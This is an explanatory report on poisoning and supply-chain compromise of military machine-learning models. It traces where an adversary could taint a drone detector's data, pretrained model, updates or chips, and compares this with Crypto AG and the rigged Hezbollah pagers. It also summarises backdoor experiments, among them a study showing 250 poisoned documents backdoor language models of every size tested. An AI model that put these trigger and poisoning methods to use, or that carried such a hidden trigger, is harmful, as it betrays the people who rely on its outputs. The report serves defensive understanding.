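# Poisoning and supply-chain compromise of military training data and models

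## How military models are trained and where an adversary can reach them

Armed forces use machine learning to find vehicles in drone footage, recognise the sound of an approaching missile and sift intercepted messages. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than hand-written rules, so whoever supplies the examples has some influence over the behaviour. In data poisoning, an adversary alters, adds or mislabels training data so that the model behaves as the adversary wants. Supply-chain compromise is a broader term for tampering with anything a developer gets from someone else, including ready-made models, software and chips.

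The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted a system that generated signatures for computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The first backdoor attack followed in 2017. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a pattern, an object or a phrase. The real-world poisoning cases the taxonomy documents affected a Microsoft chatbot, Google's spam filter and a malware-scanning service. None affected a weapon or a military sensor, so the evidence for a military threat comes mostly from experiments and from what is known about how armed forces build their models.

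### The example detector

A hypothetical system, called the example detector here, illustrates the stages. It finds vehicles in video from a small reconnaissance drone. This makes it a target recognition model, one that finds and classifies military objects in camera, infrared, radar or other sensor data. Its developer downloads a public pretrained model, which someone else has already trained on general data. A contractor labels 20,000 images. Frontline units send back 2,000 new images a week, the developer retrains the model every week, and the finished version runs on one commercial AI chip. The figures are invented, but the arrangement is similar to what Ukrainian companies do.

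Its supply chain has these links:

- the scenes that the cameras record, which the enemy partly controls
- the contractor's labels
- the weekly frontline images
- the pretrained model, from whoever published it
- the open-source software that runs the training
- the update that carries each new version to the drones
- the chip and its firmware, the low-level software built into it

### From footage to a working drone

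The detector is a neural network, a long calculation with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds an image into the network and compares the boxes and class names it outputs with the ones a human annotator supplied. The software summarizes the difference as a single number, the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. It repeats this for each image and goes through the whole dataset many times. This process doesn't check whether the labels are correct, so a wrong label changes the parameters just as a correct one does.

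The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers for *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which describes in detail where training images come from in wartime. In 2022 a volunteer team called Avengers, later part of Ukraine's Defence Ministry, collected video from fixed cameras along major roads. That footage lost much of its value when Russian forces left the north, and the team turned to drone video. The collection now holds 5 million annotated frames, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*, reported that the collection receives data from thousands of cameras and infrared sensors, that it is still growing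 with new combat data, and that an agreement of August 2026 opens it to British companies.

Private firms and allies also handle military training data. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI*, reported that 500,000 hours of drone footage had gone into a training dataset for NATO and Ukrainian users. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reported that the company Enabled Intelligence was set to train drone AI on it. Each additional holder adds an entry to the data's provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled or changed it.

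An adversary can influence data collection without breaking into any system. Russian units control how their own vehicles look when a Ukrainian drone films them, and anyone can post a picture on social media, which CSIS lists among the sources companies draw on. Changing an image after the camera has recorded it, however, requires access to the drone's data link or to the storage behind it.

Labeling is slow manual work, and Ukraine's Defence Ministry did not have the staff for it. Volunteers and private companies did much of it, following written standards that the Avengers team drew up to keep the results consistent. To tamper with the labels, an adversary would need an annotator's account, a recruit inside the labeling firm, or permission to edit the label files. The standards help prevent careless errors, but they help less against an annotator who follows the format and deliberately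 gives the wrong answer.

Few military developers train models from scratch. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, that developing military vision systems without pretrained models or open datasets is extremely time-consuming and sometimes impossible. They took pretrained detectors from the widely used YOLO family and fine-tuned them (trained them further for a particular task) on a dataset of just 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. The untampered models scored above 94% on the test images, though the vehicles in those images are fairly large, so real drone footage would be harder. Developers in Ukraine also take publicly available models and train them on battlefield data, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*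 (2025).

To compromise the pretrained model, an adversary has to publish a tampered model that developers want to use or break into the account of a publisher they already trust. Many pretrained models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and modify their parameters, so producing a tampered copy is easier than getting a developer to choose it.

Fine-tuning usually happens at the company that makes the drone or its software, but Ukraine also runs shared training environments. One of them, Brave1 Dataroom, is built on software from the US company Palantir and offers visual and thermal images of aerial targets that service members collected, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*. By June 2026 more than 100 companies were using it, according to the ministry's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*.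 The Avengers team runs a comparable environment. The protection CSIS describes there keeps sensitive footage from leaking, which is a separate problem from blocking bad images or doctored software libraries. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an attacker may change the training code itself, including third-party libraries or the random number generator, without altering any images.

The next step is testing, for which the Avengers team keeps a validation set whose content does not overlap with the training data. For a given Russian tank, the set includes images with other paint colours, camouflage, bushes and anti-drone netting. This is a sensible way to catch a model that performs poorly, but an adversary can hide a backdoor without access to the validation set, because images without the trigger never activate it. To hide a general loss of accuracy, the adversary would also have to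 alter the validation images or the reported scores.

The finished model is then loaded onto a small computer on the drone. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module, which consists of a camera and a computer board with software, costs around $50 to $100. That price is too low to justify designing a custom chip. Ukraine still relies on outside suppliers for chips and electronics, and buys whichever Chinese and American components are cost-efficient, according to an interview in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. An adversary at this stage would need access to the chip maker, a distributor, or whoever assembles the module and writes its firmware.

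Models are replaced often because both armies keep changing their decoys and camouflage, and CSIS found Ukrainian engineers retraining frequently to keep up. When a new type of drone appears, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of acoustic sensors, needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then upgrades the software of all its stations remotely. An adversary could try to seize the update channel, or could get tainted samples into the next batch of training data so that the developer distributes a poisoned model. MITRE D3FEND's *Poison AI/ML Training Data*, an entry in a US catalogue of cyber techniques, describes the second route for space systems, where operators would send a poisoned model to the spacecraft as a routine update.

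Updating is also the stage with the best real-world evidence of poisoning. In all three incidents that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attackers acted after the system's release and relied on continuous updates to take in their samples. Those systems accepted input from almost anyone on the internet, which a frontline video feed does not. Still, for the example detector, the weekly batch seems a more sensible first concern than the original 20,000 images.

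Insiders can give an adversary access at any of these points. In the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), the US Army lawyer Aaron Conti argues that the United States should covertly poison rival militaries' models. He rates using a compromised engineer on the other side as the most difficult and riskiest route, but also the most likely to succeed. He lists foreign laboratories, procurement contractors and data repositories as places to gain access, and warns that American reliance on open-source, commercial and foreign-derived datasets exposes the United States to the same attacks. The paper advocates a policy and cites no actual case of a poisoned military model.

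### What counts as which attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge of the system. The attacker's goal may be to make the model useless (an availability attack), to make it give the answers the attacker wants (an integrity attack) or to extract private information from it. They list six capabilities. Five are things an attacker can do: control the training data, the model's parameters, the source code or the inputs at the time of use, or query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction that marks attacks in which the adversary cannot change the labels. They classify direct changes to the parameters as model poisoning, separate from data poisoning. Model poisoning is often the relevant threat for a developer who downloads a pretrained model.

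People often run four of the resulting attack types together.

| Attack | What the adversary changes | Effect | Does ordinary testing reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability poisoning | Training data or parameters | The model gets worse across the board | Usually, because accuracy drops |
| Targeted poisoning | Training data | Wrong answers on a few inputs chosen in advance, with no trigger | Only if the test includes those inputs |
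| Backdoor poisoning | Training data, parameters or code, and later the input | Wrong answers whenever the trigger appears | Only if the test includes the trigger |
| Evasion | Only the input at the moment of use | Wrong answers from an untampered model | Only if testers try the same deception |

Availability poisoning is the cruder attack. In its simplest form, label flipping, the adversary attaches wrong labels to training images. Vassilev and colleagues note that this may require mislabeling a large share of the dataset, and that developers can usually detect such attacks by monitoring standard performance metrics. A developer who sees the example detector's accuracy fall after retraining can go back to last week's version. The attack can still do real damage before then, particularly in the middle of an offensive.

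A backdoored model can pass the same checks. The attack is awkward for the adversary, who normally has to taint the training process and later present the trigger to the finished model. The second step can be the obstacle in civilian settings, but it may be easy in war because the adversary owns the vehicles the model is meant to detect. Liezenga and colleagues consider it improbable that an enemy could edit images inside a well-defended military system during use, but think a printed patch on a tank or a building might be enough. Such a patch is a physical trigger, meaning that it is present in the scene and reaches the model through its sensor. If they are right, the defender's best chance to stop a backdoor is before the tainted model leaves the developer.

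Adversaries can poison training data with or without false labels. In a clean-label attack, the adversary subtly alters images but leaves their labels correct, so a reviewer who compares the two finds nothing wrong. Vassilev and colleagues call this the more realistic scenario, since many attackers can supply data but can't control how it is labeled. Clean-label attacks typically need more poisoned samples than attacks that use false labels.

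Evasion deceives a model without tampering with it. Examples include camouflage, inflatable tanks and patterns computed to confuse a neural network. Evasion and a backdoor can look identical to an operator, since either can make a detector miss a truck with an odd marking. Developers respond to evasion by adding examples of the new deception to the training data and retraining. With a backdoor, the data or the model itself is suspect, and retraining on the same material may preserve the problem. To help distinguish the two, developers can test the marking on a second model that shares none of the suspect data or parameters. If that model also fails, a backdoor is less likely, because evasion patterns often work on more than one model.

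A model can also learn a trigger by accident, and this possibility has to be ruled out before blaming an adversary. In FedScoop's *Army looks to block data ‘poisoning’ in facial recognition, AI*, MaryAnne Fields of the Army Research Office described "natural triggers", which arise when a dataset is too small or too uniform. If every photo of a man called Frank shows him in a hat, the model may identify other men in hats as Frank. Fields saw a trade-off in database size, because a bigger database gives an adversary more room to insert poisoned data, while a smaller one produces more natural triggers. The example detector could learn one if, say, most of its pictures of a certain truck came from the same snowy field.

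### How to measure an attack

Nearly every experiment on backdoors uses three figures. The poisoning rate is the share of training samples that are tainted. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the adversary intended. Clean accuracy is how well the model performs on inputs with no trigger. An adversary wants a low poisoning rate and high values for the other two.

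A published poisoning rate is hard to interpret without knowing which set of data the researchers used as the total. Suppose an adversary taints 20 of the 2,000 images in one week's batch for the example detector. The poisoning rate is 1% if the developer fine-tunes on the new batch alone, but about 0.09% if the developer retrains on all 22,000 images.

An attack success rate also needs to be compared with how often the model makes the same mistake when the trigger is absent. In one run by Liezenga and colleagues, with 30% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on 39.4% of triggered images. The F1 score on clean images, which combines how many of a model's detections are correct with how many of the real objects it finds, fell from 94.9% to 79.9%. Across their experiments, however, the models often put images without a trigger into the adversary's chosen class at a similar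 or higher rate. Much of the apparent success may therefore have come from the false labels alone, with the trigger patch contributing little.

### Text as well as images

Language models have also entered military decision support, where they summarise intelligence and help propose targets and courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Anthropic's Claude is reportedly part of Palantir's Maven Smart System. They list poisoned training data, tampered models with hidden triggers and misleading inputs during operations as separate ways such systems can fail. The training text is hard to police because developers collect it from all over the internet. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker may be able to buy web domains that a published dataset still points to and replace the content.

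Some of the text comes directly from the enemy. Griselda, a Ukrainian system that CSIS describes, extracts intelligence from intercepted Russian communications. A false message planted in those communications to fool the analysis would be an attempt to deceive the system while it is in use. If developers later trained a model on the stored intercepts, the same message would become poisoned training data.

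## Crypto AG, the Farewell Dossier and other sabotaged supplies

Experiments can show that a backdoor works, but not whether an intelligence service could get one into a rival's equipment and keep it hidden. The best evidence on that question comes from older technology. States have sold their rivals weakened cipher machines and let them steal faulty chips. More recently they have hidden explosives in pagers and, reportedly, in drone goggles.

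### Crypto AG

Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold encryption machines to more than 120 countries, including Iran, Argentina, India and Pakistan. From 1970, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly owned the company. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) describes the operation using a classified CIA history and a parallel BND account.

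American influence over the company grew in stages. Its founder, Boris Hagelin, had made a fortune from cipher machines for the US Army in the Second World War. In 1951 he agreed to sell his best models only to countries that the United States approved. In the 1960s, when electronic circuits were replacing mechanical gears and his company needed outside help to keep up, he let the Americans help design its machines. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking service, designed the inner workings of a machine that Crypto released in 1967.

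A good cipher machine produces a stream of characters with no pattern for an eavesdropper to find. Peter Jenks, an NSA analyst, realised that a carefully designed circuit could appear to do this while repeating itself often enough for the NSA's computers to work out the pattern. The agency still had to intercept the messages, but the flaw sometimes cut the time needed to decode them from months to seconds. Crypto always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for everyone else.

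The two agencies paid about $5.75 million for the company. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their names behind shell companies and bearer shares, which require no registered owner. Most of the staff did not know who owned the company, and executives let them think the odd designs came from a consulting arrangement with Siemens.

At times in the 1980s, roughly 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded came from Crypto machines. American spies intercepted more than 19,000 Iranian messages during the Iran–Iraq war and could read 80% to 90% of Iran's traffic. These figures come from the agencies' own histories, which Miller warns carry the biases of the people who ran the operation. But the Soviet Union and China suspected the company's Western ties and never bought from it. Nigeria bought a large shipment, but it yielded no intelligence, and two years later a company representative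 found the machines in a warehouse, still in their packaging.

Crypto's own engineers were a constant danger to the secret. One of them, Peter Frutiger, apparently fixed the weaknesses in Syria's machines without permission, and the company fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian diplomatic traffic. Another, Mengia Caflisch, designed an algorithm so strong that the NSA feared it would be unable to read messages encrypted with it. By the time managers noticed, the algorithm was already in 50 machines, which they sold to banks. Caflisch and a colleague also tested existing models, and became convinced that they could break one by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message.

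In 1979 the agencies responded by recruiting Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor, to help design weaknesses that the staff wouldn't spot. According to the BND history, a rigged algorithm had to be "undetectable by usual statistical tests" and, if someone found it, "easily masked as implementation or human errors."

Customers had suspicions too. Argentina concluded that its machines had compromised its messages in the Falklands War, so Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and the Argentines kept buying. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described Libyan messages about the bombing of a Berlin disco, revealing that the United States had read them. Iran knew that Libya used Crypto machines, and six years later it arrested Hans Buehler, a Crypto salesman who knew nothing about the scheme. It held him for nine months, until the company paid $1 million,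 which the BND secretly supplied.

Buehler took his suspicions to the Swiss press, and at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, though Iran resumed its purchases almost immediately. The affair frightened the Germans, who agreed in 1993 to sell their share to the CIA for $17 million. The CIA continued the operation until 2018. The full story came out only in February 2020, when the Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF published their reporting on the two histories. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry later found that the country's intelligence service had known of the arrangement since 1993, while the government learned of it only in late 2019, as SecurityWeek reported.

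### The Farewell Dossier and the Siberian pipeline

In the Farewell case, the Soviet Union stole the sabotaged goods. During the 1970s, a branch of Soviet intelligence called Line X collected Western technology on a huge scale. Colonel Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated this technology, passed about 4,000 documents to French intelligence, which codenamed him Farewell. France shared the documents with the United States in 1981. They identified more than 200 Line X officers. They also showed which items the Soviets still wanted, which was more useful for planning sabotage.

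Gus Weiss, who worked on the National Security Council staff, proposed in January 1982 that the CIA supply those items itself. His article *The Farewell Dossier*, which the CIA published in 1996, describes products that would appear genuine on arrival and fail later. By his account, doctored computer chips got into Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went onto a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon also planted misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. This misleading information is probably the closest of these examples to data poisoning, since it was meant to make Soviet designers learn the wrong thing.

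Weiss gives no end date for the programme and writes that the Soviets never detected it. Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death, and the investigation uncovered his spying. The Soviet authorities executed him in 1983 according to Weiss, or in 1985 according to other accounts. NATO governments used his documents to expel or compromise about 200 Soviet intelligence officers and their sources. Some details of the doctored technology appeared in the trade magazine *Aviation Week* in 1986 and in a 1995 book, according to The Moscow Times. Weiss was describing his own idea and gives no figures for the damage, so his article is better evidence that the programme existed than that it achieved much.

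In 2004, Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, claimed in his memoir *At the Abyss* that the CIA had tampered with software for a Soviet gas pipeline. According to Reed, pumps, turbines and valves malfunctioned in 1982 and caused "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space." The Moscow Times quoted the passage in a sceptical column.

Vasily Pchelintsev, who then headed the KGB in the Siberian region of Tyumen, denied it. He told The Moscow Times that there had been a gas explosion that year, but on a pipeline serving Chelyabinsk, not the one to Western Europe. He blamed poor construction, said workers rebuilt the damaged sections in a day, and knew of no other gas explosion in the region that year. A KGB veteran has reason to deny a CIA success, but V. D. Zakhmatov, an explosion-safety expert who oversaw Soviet pipelines in the 1980s, raised a separate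 objection. He said the Soviet Union did not yet use digital control on its pipelines, which would have left no software to sabotage. Weiss, who had every reason to mention a spectacular result, wrote only of flawed turbines. The story of the explosion seems more likely to be a legend than a real case of sabotage.

### Exploding pagers and drone goggles

The result of the 2024 attacks on Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, is not in doubt. Israel Hayom (2024), citing the New York Times, reported that Israeli intelligence had set up a shell company in Hungary, BAC Consulting, which posed as a pager manufacturer. BAC made ordinary pagers for regular clients and put the explosive PETN in the batteries of those it made for Hezbollah. Shipments to Lebanon began in the summer of 2022 and increased after Hezbollah's leader told his followers to switch to simpler devices.

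As cover, the pagers carried the brand of a real Taiwanese company, Gold Apollo. Ynet's *How Israel's bulky pager fooled Hezbollah*, drawing on a Reuters investigation, reported that web pages for the model and its battery appeared in September 2023 on the site of a supposed distributor. The explosives made the pager bulky, which might have put buyers off. A former Israeli agent described false YouTube advertisements that promoted it as waterproof, dustproof and long-lasting, and said it took two weeks to persuade Hezbollah to accept the heavier model (Fortune, 2024).

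The pagers exploded on 17 September 2024, and rigged walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The pagers killed 12 people and injured nearly 3,000, and the walkie-talkies killed 20, according to early figures in The Algemeiner's *Israel Used Shell Company to Make Hezbollah's Exploding Pagers*. L'Orient Today's *How rigged devices and front companies sparked deadly explosions in Lebanon* gave a total of more than 40 dead. Each pager held up to three grams of explosive, which had gone unnoticed for months, according to a security source in ASIS International's *Exploding Pager Attack Puts Spotlight on Tampering Along the Supply Chain*.

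The evidence is much thinner for the goggles that Russian drone pilots reportedly received in early 2025. These pilots wear goggles to see through the drone's camera, and both armies rely partly on donated equipment. The NZ Herald reported that a spokesman for a Russian military supplier told the state news agency TASS that someone called "Roman" had donated a batch as humanitarian aid, and that every set contained plastic explosive. The goggles would explode when a pilot switched them on. Volunteers passed them along without knowing about the explosive, and the Russian authorities intercepted several because the boxes looked suspicious, according to The War Zone's *Explosive-Laden Goggles Sent To Russian FPV Drone Operators*.

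Nobody has established how many people the goggles hurt. Euromaidan Press (2025) relayed a Telegram channel's claim that units had received about 80 sets and that at least eight pilots were injured, but other Russian sources said the plot came to light before any set went off. A source in Ukrainian military intelligence claimed responsibility for the operation in an interview with The Kyiv Independent, which couldn't verify the account. Even a failed attempt might have had some value because it could make soldiers afraid to wear their goggles, as Task & Purpose pointed out.

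### The elliptic curves that were probably sound

People can also fear tampering in technology that nobody has tampered with. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves, mathematical structures that computers use for digital signatures. Each curve was generated from an arbitrary number called a seed. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation.

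Critics worried that the NSA knew of a secret weakness in a small share of curves, and could have tried seeds until one produced a weak curve, then presented the result as random. This was a reasonable fear, because the NSA did put a backdoor in the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, as Cook (2026) notes in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*. The innocent explanation was a story that an NSA mathematician, Jerry Solinas, had generated the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but no one could find the exact phrase.

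In October 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found that the NIST elliptic curve seeds actually came from a standard random number generator that took the current time as its starting point. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with a separate program.

The finding matters because a clock limits how freely the NSA could have chosen the seeds. If it could choose any of the roughly 63 million seconds in 1997 and 1998, and then any of the first 16 suitable candidates that the generator produced, it had about a billion options, or 30 bits of freedom. In 2017, two cryptographers described a technique for choosing a weak curve that would have exploited 70 bits, about a trillion times as many options. Valsorda concludes that the discovery rules out that technique, and that 30 bits are too few to embed any backdoor that only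 the NSA could use. The method yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA used, and no one knows why the agency skipped the others. The allowance for 16 candidates is meant to cover this.

Most specialists had always trusted the curves, but the speculation lasted a quarter of a century and, in Valsorda's view, harmed confidence in sound cryptography. A short note from the NSA in 2000 explaining how it had made the seeds could have prevented most of it.

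### What carries over to models

Spying and sabotage need different kinds of secrecy. Crypto AG was useful only as long as customers trusted its machines, so its owners had to protect the secret for decades. The explosives in the pagers had to stay hidden only until they were detonated, which also ended the access.

A backdoor in the example detector would fall somewhere between the two. Its purpose would be sabotage, but using it once need not expose it. Detectors often miss vehicles, so an operator who later learned of an undetected truck would probably blame the light or the netting. Crypto's designers had to work to make their flaws look like human error, whereas a poisoned model's failures would already look much like ordinary mistakes. That explanation becomes less plausible if every missed truck carries the same marking, so an adversary has a reason to plant a backdoor in peacetime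 and save it for an important moment in a war.

Saving a backdoor for later is risky, though. Many governments kept their Crypto machines for years because they never got around to replacing them, but any weekly retraining of the example detector might weaken its backdoor. Israeli agents tested their pagers on dummies, but an adversary who only slips tainted images into another army's training data can't easily check whether the model learned the trigger, and may never find out.

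Crypto and BAC both sold sound products to some customers and rigged ones to others, so a supplier's good reputation elsewhere was no protection. The same could happen with a model, an update or a batch of chips that a supplier prepares for one army. Targeting one customer this way is harder with a public pretrained model, because a developer can check that its copy matches everyone else's. The adversary would have to put the backdoor in the public version, where an outsider might notice it, as one did in 2024 with the backdoor in XZ Utils, an open-source compression tool.

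The comparison looks worst for the defender when it comes to inspection, because no one can look at a detector's millions of parameters and see which ones are wrong. By contrast, someone who opens a pair of goggles can recognise plastic explosive, and Crypto's engineers knew that a repeating pattern in a cipher was a fault.

The Farewell case depended on knowing what the other side wanted to steal. An adversary who wants to poison a model needs similar knowledge, such as which datasets its developers download or which intercepted messages they store. An army that trains on captured or stolen material takes the same risk as Line X did.

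Weiss argued that his plan would succeed even if the KGB discovered it, because the Soviets would then distrust everything that Line X had collected. His argument was never tested, since by his own account they didn't find out. The elliptic curves support it to some extent, but Argentina and Iran both suspected their cipher machines and kept buying them. Suspicion probably does the most damage when people can easily stop using the equipment. If a drone crew hears a rumour about their detector, they can switch it off and watch the video themselves, which is slower, so the adversary would gain something without poisoning anything.

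Clearing a model of suspicion would also be harder than clearing the curves. Valsorda needed only a short program to regenerate the seeds exactly. Even if a developer managed to regenerate a trained model exactly, this would show only that the training followed the stated recipe, and the data could still be tainted.

### Confirmed poisoning of military models

Neither the NIST taxonomy nor Conti cites a confirmed case of a poisoned military model, though Conti would have had good reason to. This is fairly weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The CIA owned Crypto AG for almost half a century before the agency's own records became public, even though thousands of machines and a suspicious research department could have exposed the operation. An army might never notice that its model was poisoned, and if it did, it would have little reason to tell anyone. Unproven claims, such as the long-running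 allegations about backdoors in commercial chips, are no substitute for a confirmed case either.

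## How a backdoor is learned and how much tainted data it takes

Laboratory findings are fairly consistent on how a model learns a trigger, but findings on how much tainted data it takes range from a few hundred examples in a very large dataset to 40% of a small one.

### How training picks up a trigger

Suppose an adversary adds an orange square to some of the tank pictures in a training set and labels those tanks as trucks. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss across all the pictures. Associating the square with the label "truck" lets the model fit the false labels without raising its loss on the ordinary pictures, because none of them contains the square. Classifying all tanks as trucks would also fit the false labels, but it would raise the loss on every correctly labeled tank. The square looks much the same every time, so each poisoned picture pushes the parameters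 in roughly the same direction, and the model learns to use the square to predict the label.

In symbols, let x be an ordinary image and y its correct label. Let T(x) be the same image with the trigger added, and t the label that the adversary wants. A backdoored model f meets two conditions:

- f(x) = y for ordinary images
- f(T(x)) = t for images with the trigger

Real models satisfy f(x) = y and f(T(x)) = t only some of the time. Clean accuracy measures how often the first holds, and the attack success rate measures how often the second does.

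An adversary who can taint the data doesn't need to change the training procedure. If L is the loss on a single image, training looks for the parameters that minimise this sum:

total loss = Σ L(f(x), y) over the clean images + Σ L(f(T(x)), t) over the poisoned images

Reducing the clean part brings the model closer to f(x) = y, and reducing the poisoned part brings it closer to f(T(x)) = t.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg were the first to demonstrate such a backdoor, in *BadNets* (2017). They imagined a customer who pays someone else to train a model and checks only its accuracy on held-back test images. In their simplest experiment, they lit up one pixel in the corner of some pictures of handwritten digits and changed those pictures' labels. They repeated this for all 90 ways of relabeling one digit as another. The models produced the adversary's chosen label on at least 99.9% of the triggered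 images, while their error on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. Some filters in the network's first layer, which respond to simple visual patterns, now responded specifically to the trigger.

They then poisoned a detector trained on 8,612 images of American traffic signs, so that it would mistake a stop sign with a small sticker on it for a speed-limit sign. This worked on 90% to 94% of stop signs, depending on the sticker. Average accuracy on signs without a sticker barely changed when the sticker used in the attack was a yellow square or a flower. With a picture of a bomb, average accuracy fell from 90.0% to 87.1% and accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, which a careful tester might have noticed.

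In the digit experiments, the attack worked when poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. Larger shares made the trigger more reliable but increased errors on ordinary images.

### TNO's test on military vehicles

A detector is harder to backdoor than a model that gives one label per image, because it has to find and name every object in the scene. *BadDet* (2022) describes four attacks on detectors, in which the trigger makes a false object appear, changes the class of a nearby object, changes the class of every object in the image, or makes an object disappear.

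Liezenga and colleagues at TNO adapted the version that changes every object. They blended a colourful patch into the top left corner of some of their training images and relabeled the vehicles in those images as military trucks. The full dataset had 1,456 images with 2,438 vehicles. They then fine-tuned two pretrained detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, and measured the F1 score on clean test images and the attack success rate on test images with the patch. They repeated this for nine patch sizes, from 10 to 50 pixels wide. The table gives the average over these sizes, with the lowest and highest results in brackets. They tried the 20% rate only on YOLOv10.

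| Model | Poisoning rate | Attack success rate | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2% |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 21.9% (17.3–28.9) | 81.5% (77.4–86.0) |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 42.6% (35.0–52.2) | 67.0% (62.0–75.1) |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9% |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 7.6% (5.2–10.0) | 90.3% (87.9–92.2) |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 23.1% (17.3–39.4) | 83.3% (79.9–86.1) |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 42.7% (37.1–49.5) | 69.2% (64.6–76.7) |

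This attack would serve an adversary poorly. Poisoning 20% of the images achieved very little, and poisoning 40% damaged the detector so badly that any test with correct labels would reveal a problem.

The damage comes from the vehicles in the poisoned pictures. A mislabeled tank still has tracks and a turret, so unless the model relies on the patch alone, it also learns to associate those features with trucks. At a 40% poisoning rate, a large minority of the tank pictures are mislabeled this way. When the rate doubled from 20% to 40%, YOLOv10's average drop in F1 grew more than fivefold, from 4.6 points to 25.7.

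This confusion probably accounts for much of the apparent success, because the TNO models often misclassified clean images at least as frequently as triggered ones. The patch-size results support the same explanation. Size made no consistent difference, even though a 50-pixel patch has 25 times the area of a 10-pixel one and should be easier to learn, and the best result at a 30% rate came from the smallest patch. Liezenga and colleagues also suspect that the false labels, not the patch, cause the errors. A control model trained on the same false labels without the patch would show how much the patch adds.

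The dataset was also small and had mostly ground-level views, so it provides little evidence about drone footage. The TNO team then built AutoDetect, a detector for poisoned images, which a later section covers.

Other researchers have had more success with detectors. The original *BadDet* attack on YOLOv3, also at a 30% poisoning rate, succeeded on 48.5% of triggered images from one large public dataset and 75.7% from another, according to Liezenga and colleagues. *BadDet+* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2026) placed the trigger on the object itself, which may be easier for a detector to learn than a patch in the corner of the picture. In its tests on traffic signs, poisoned data alone changed the class that a YOLOv5 detector assigned to 96.6% of triggered signs and lowered the detector's standard accuracy score by 4.6 points.

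The same attack on another detector, Faster R-CNN, had a 95.7% success rate, but the detector also gave the correct class for 85.7% of the triggered signs. An operator would often have seen two labels on one sign, so the usual success rate greatly overstates what the adversary achieved. Attacks meant to make detectors miss objects were even less reliable, and adding more poisoned data mostly just reduced accuracy on clean images. Dunnett and colleagues got more consistent results by changing the loss calculation as well as the data, but that requires control of the training process.

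At the low end of poisoning rates, *CIS-BA* (2025) used a person holding an umbrella overhead as the trigger for YOLOv3. On one test video, the attack success rate stopped rising once the poisoning rate passed 0.9%, and normal detection stayed stable. That poisoning rate is about a thirtieth of the lowest that TNO tried on the same model.

### The 250-document study

The best-known result for language models comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, working with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier studies had assumed that an adversary must control a certain percentage of the training text, which would make large models difficult to poison because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models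 from scratch.

The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of them were trained on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest of these was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half were of the two smallest sizes and were trained on half or double that many tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. Each document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after the phrase.

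To measure the attack's success, the researchers gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of 50 meant visibly degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

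Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to answer in German whenever a trigger appeared. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. The formula they fitted to these results implies that the larger dataset requires only about five more poisoned examples, although they warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

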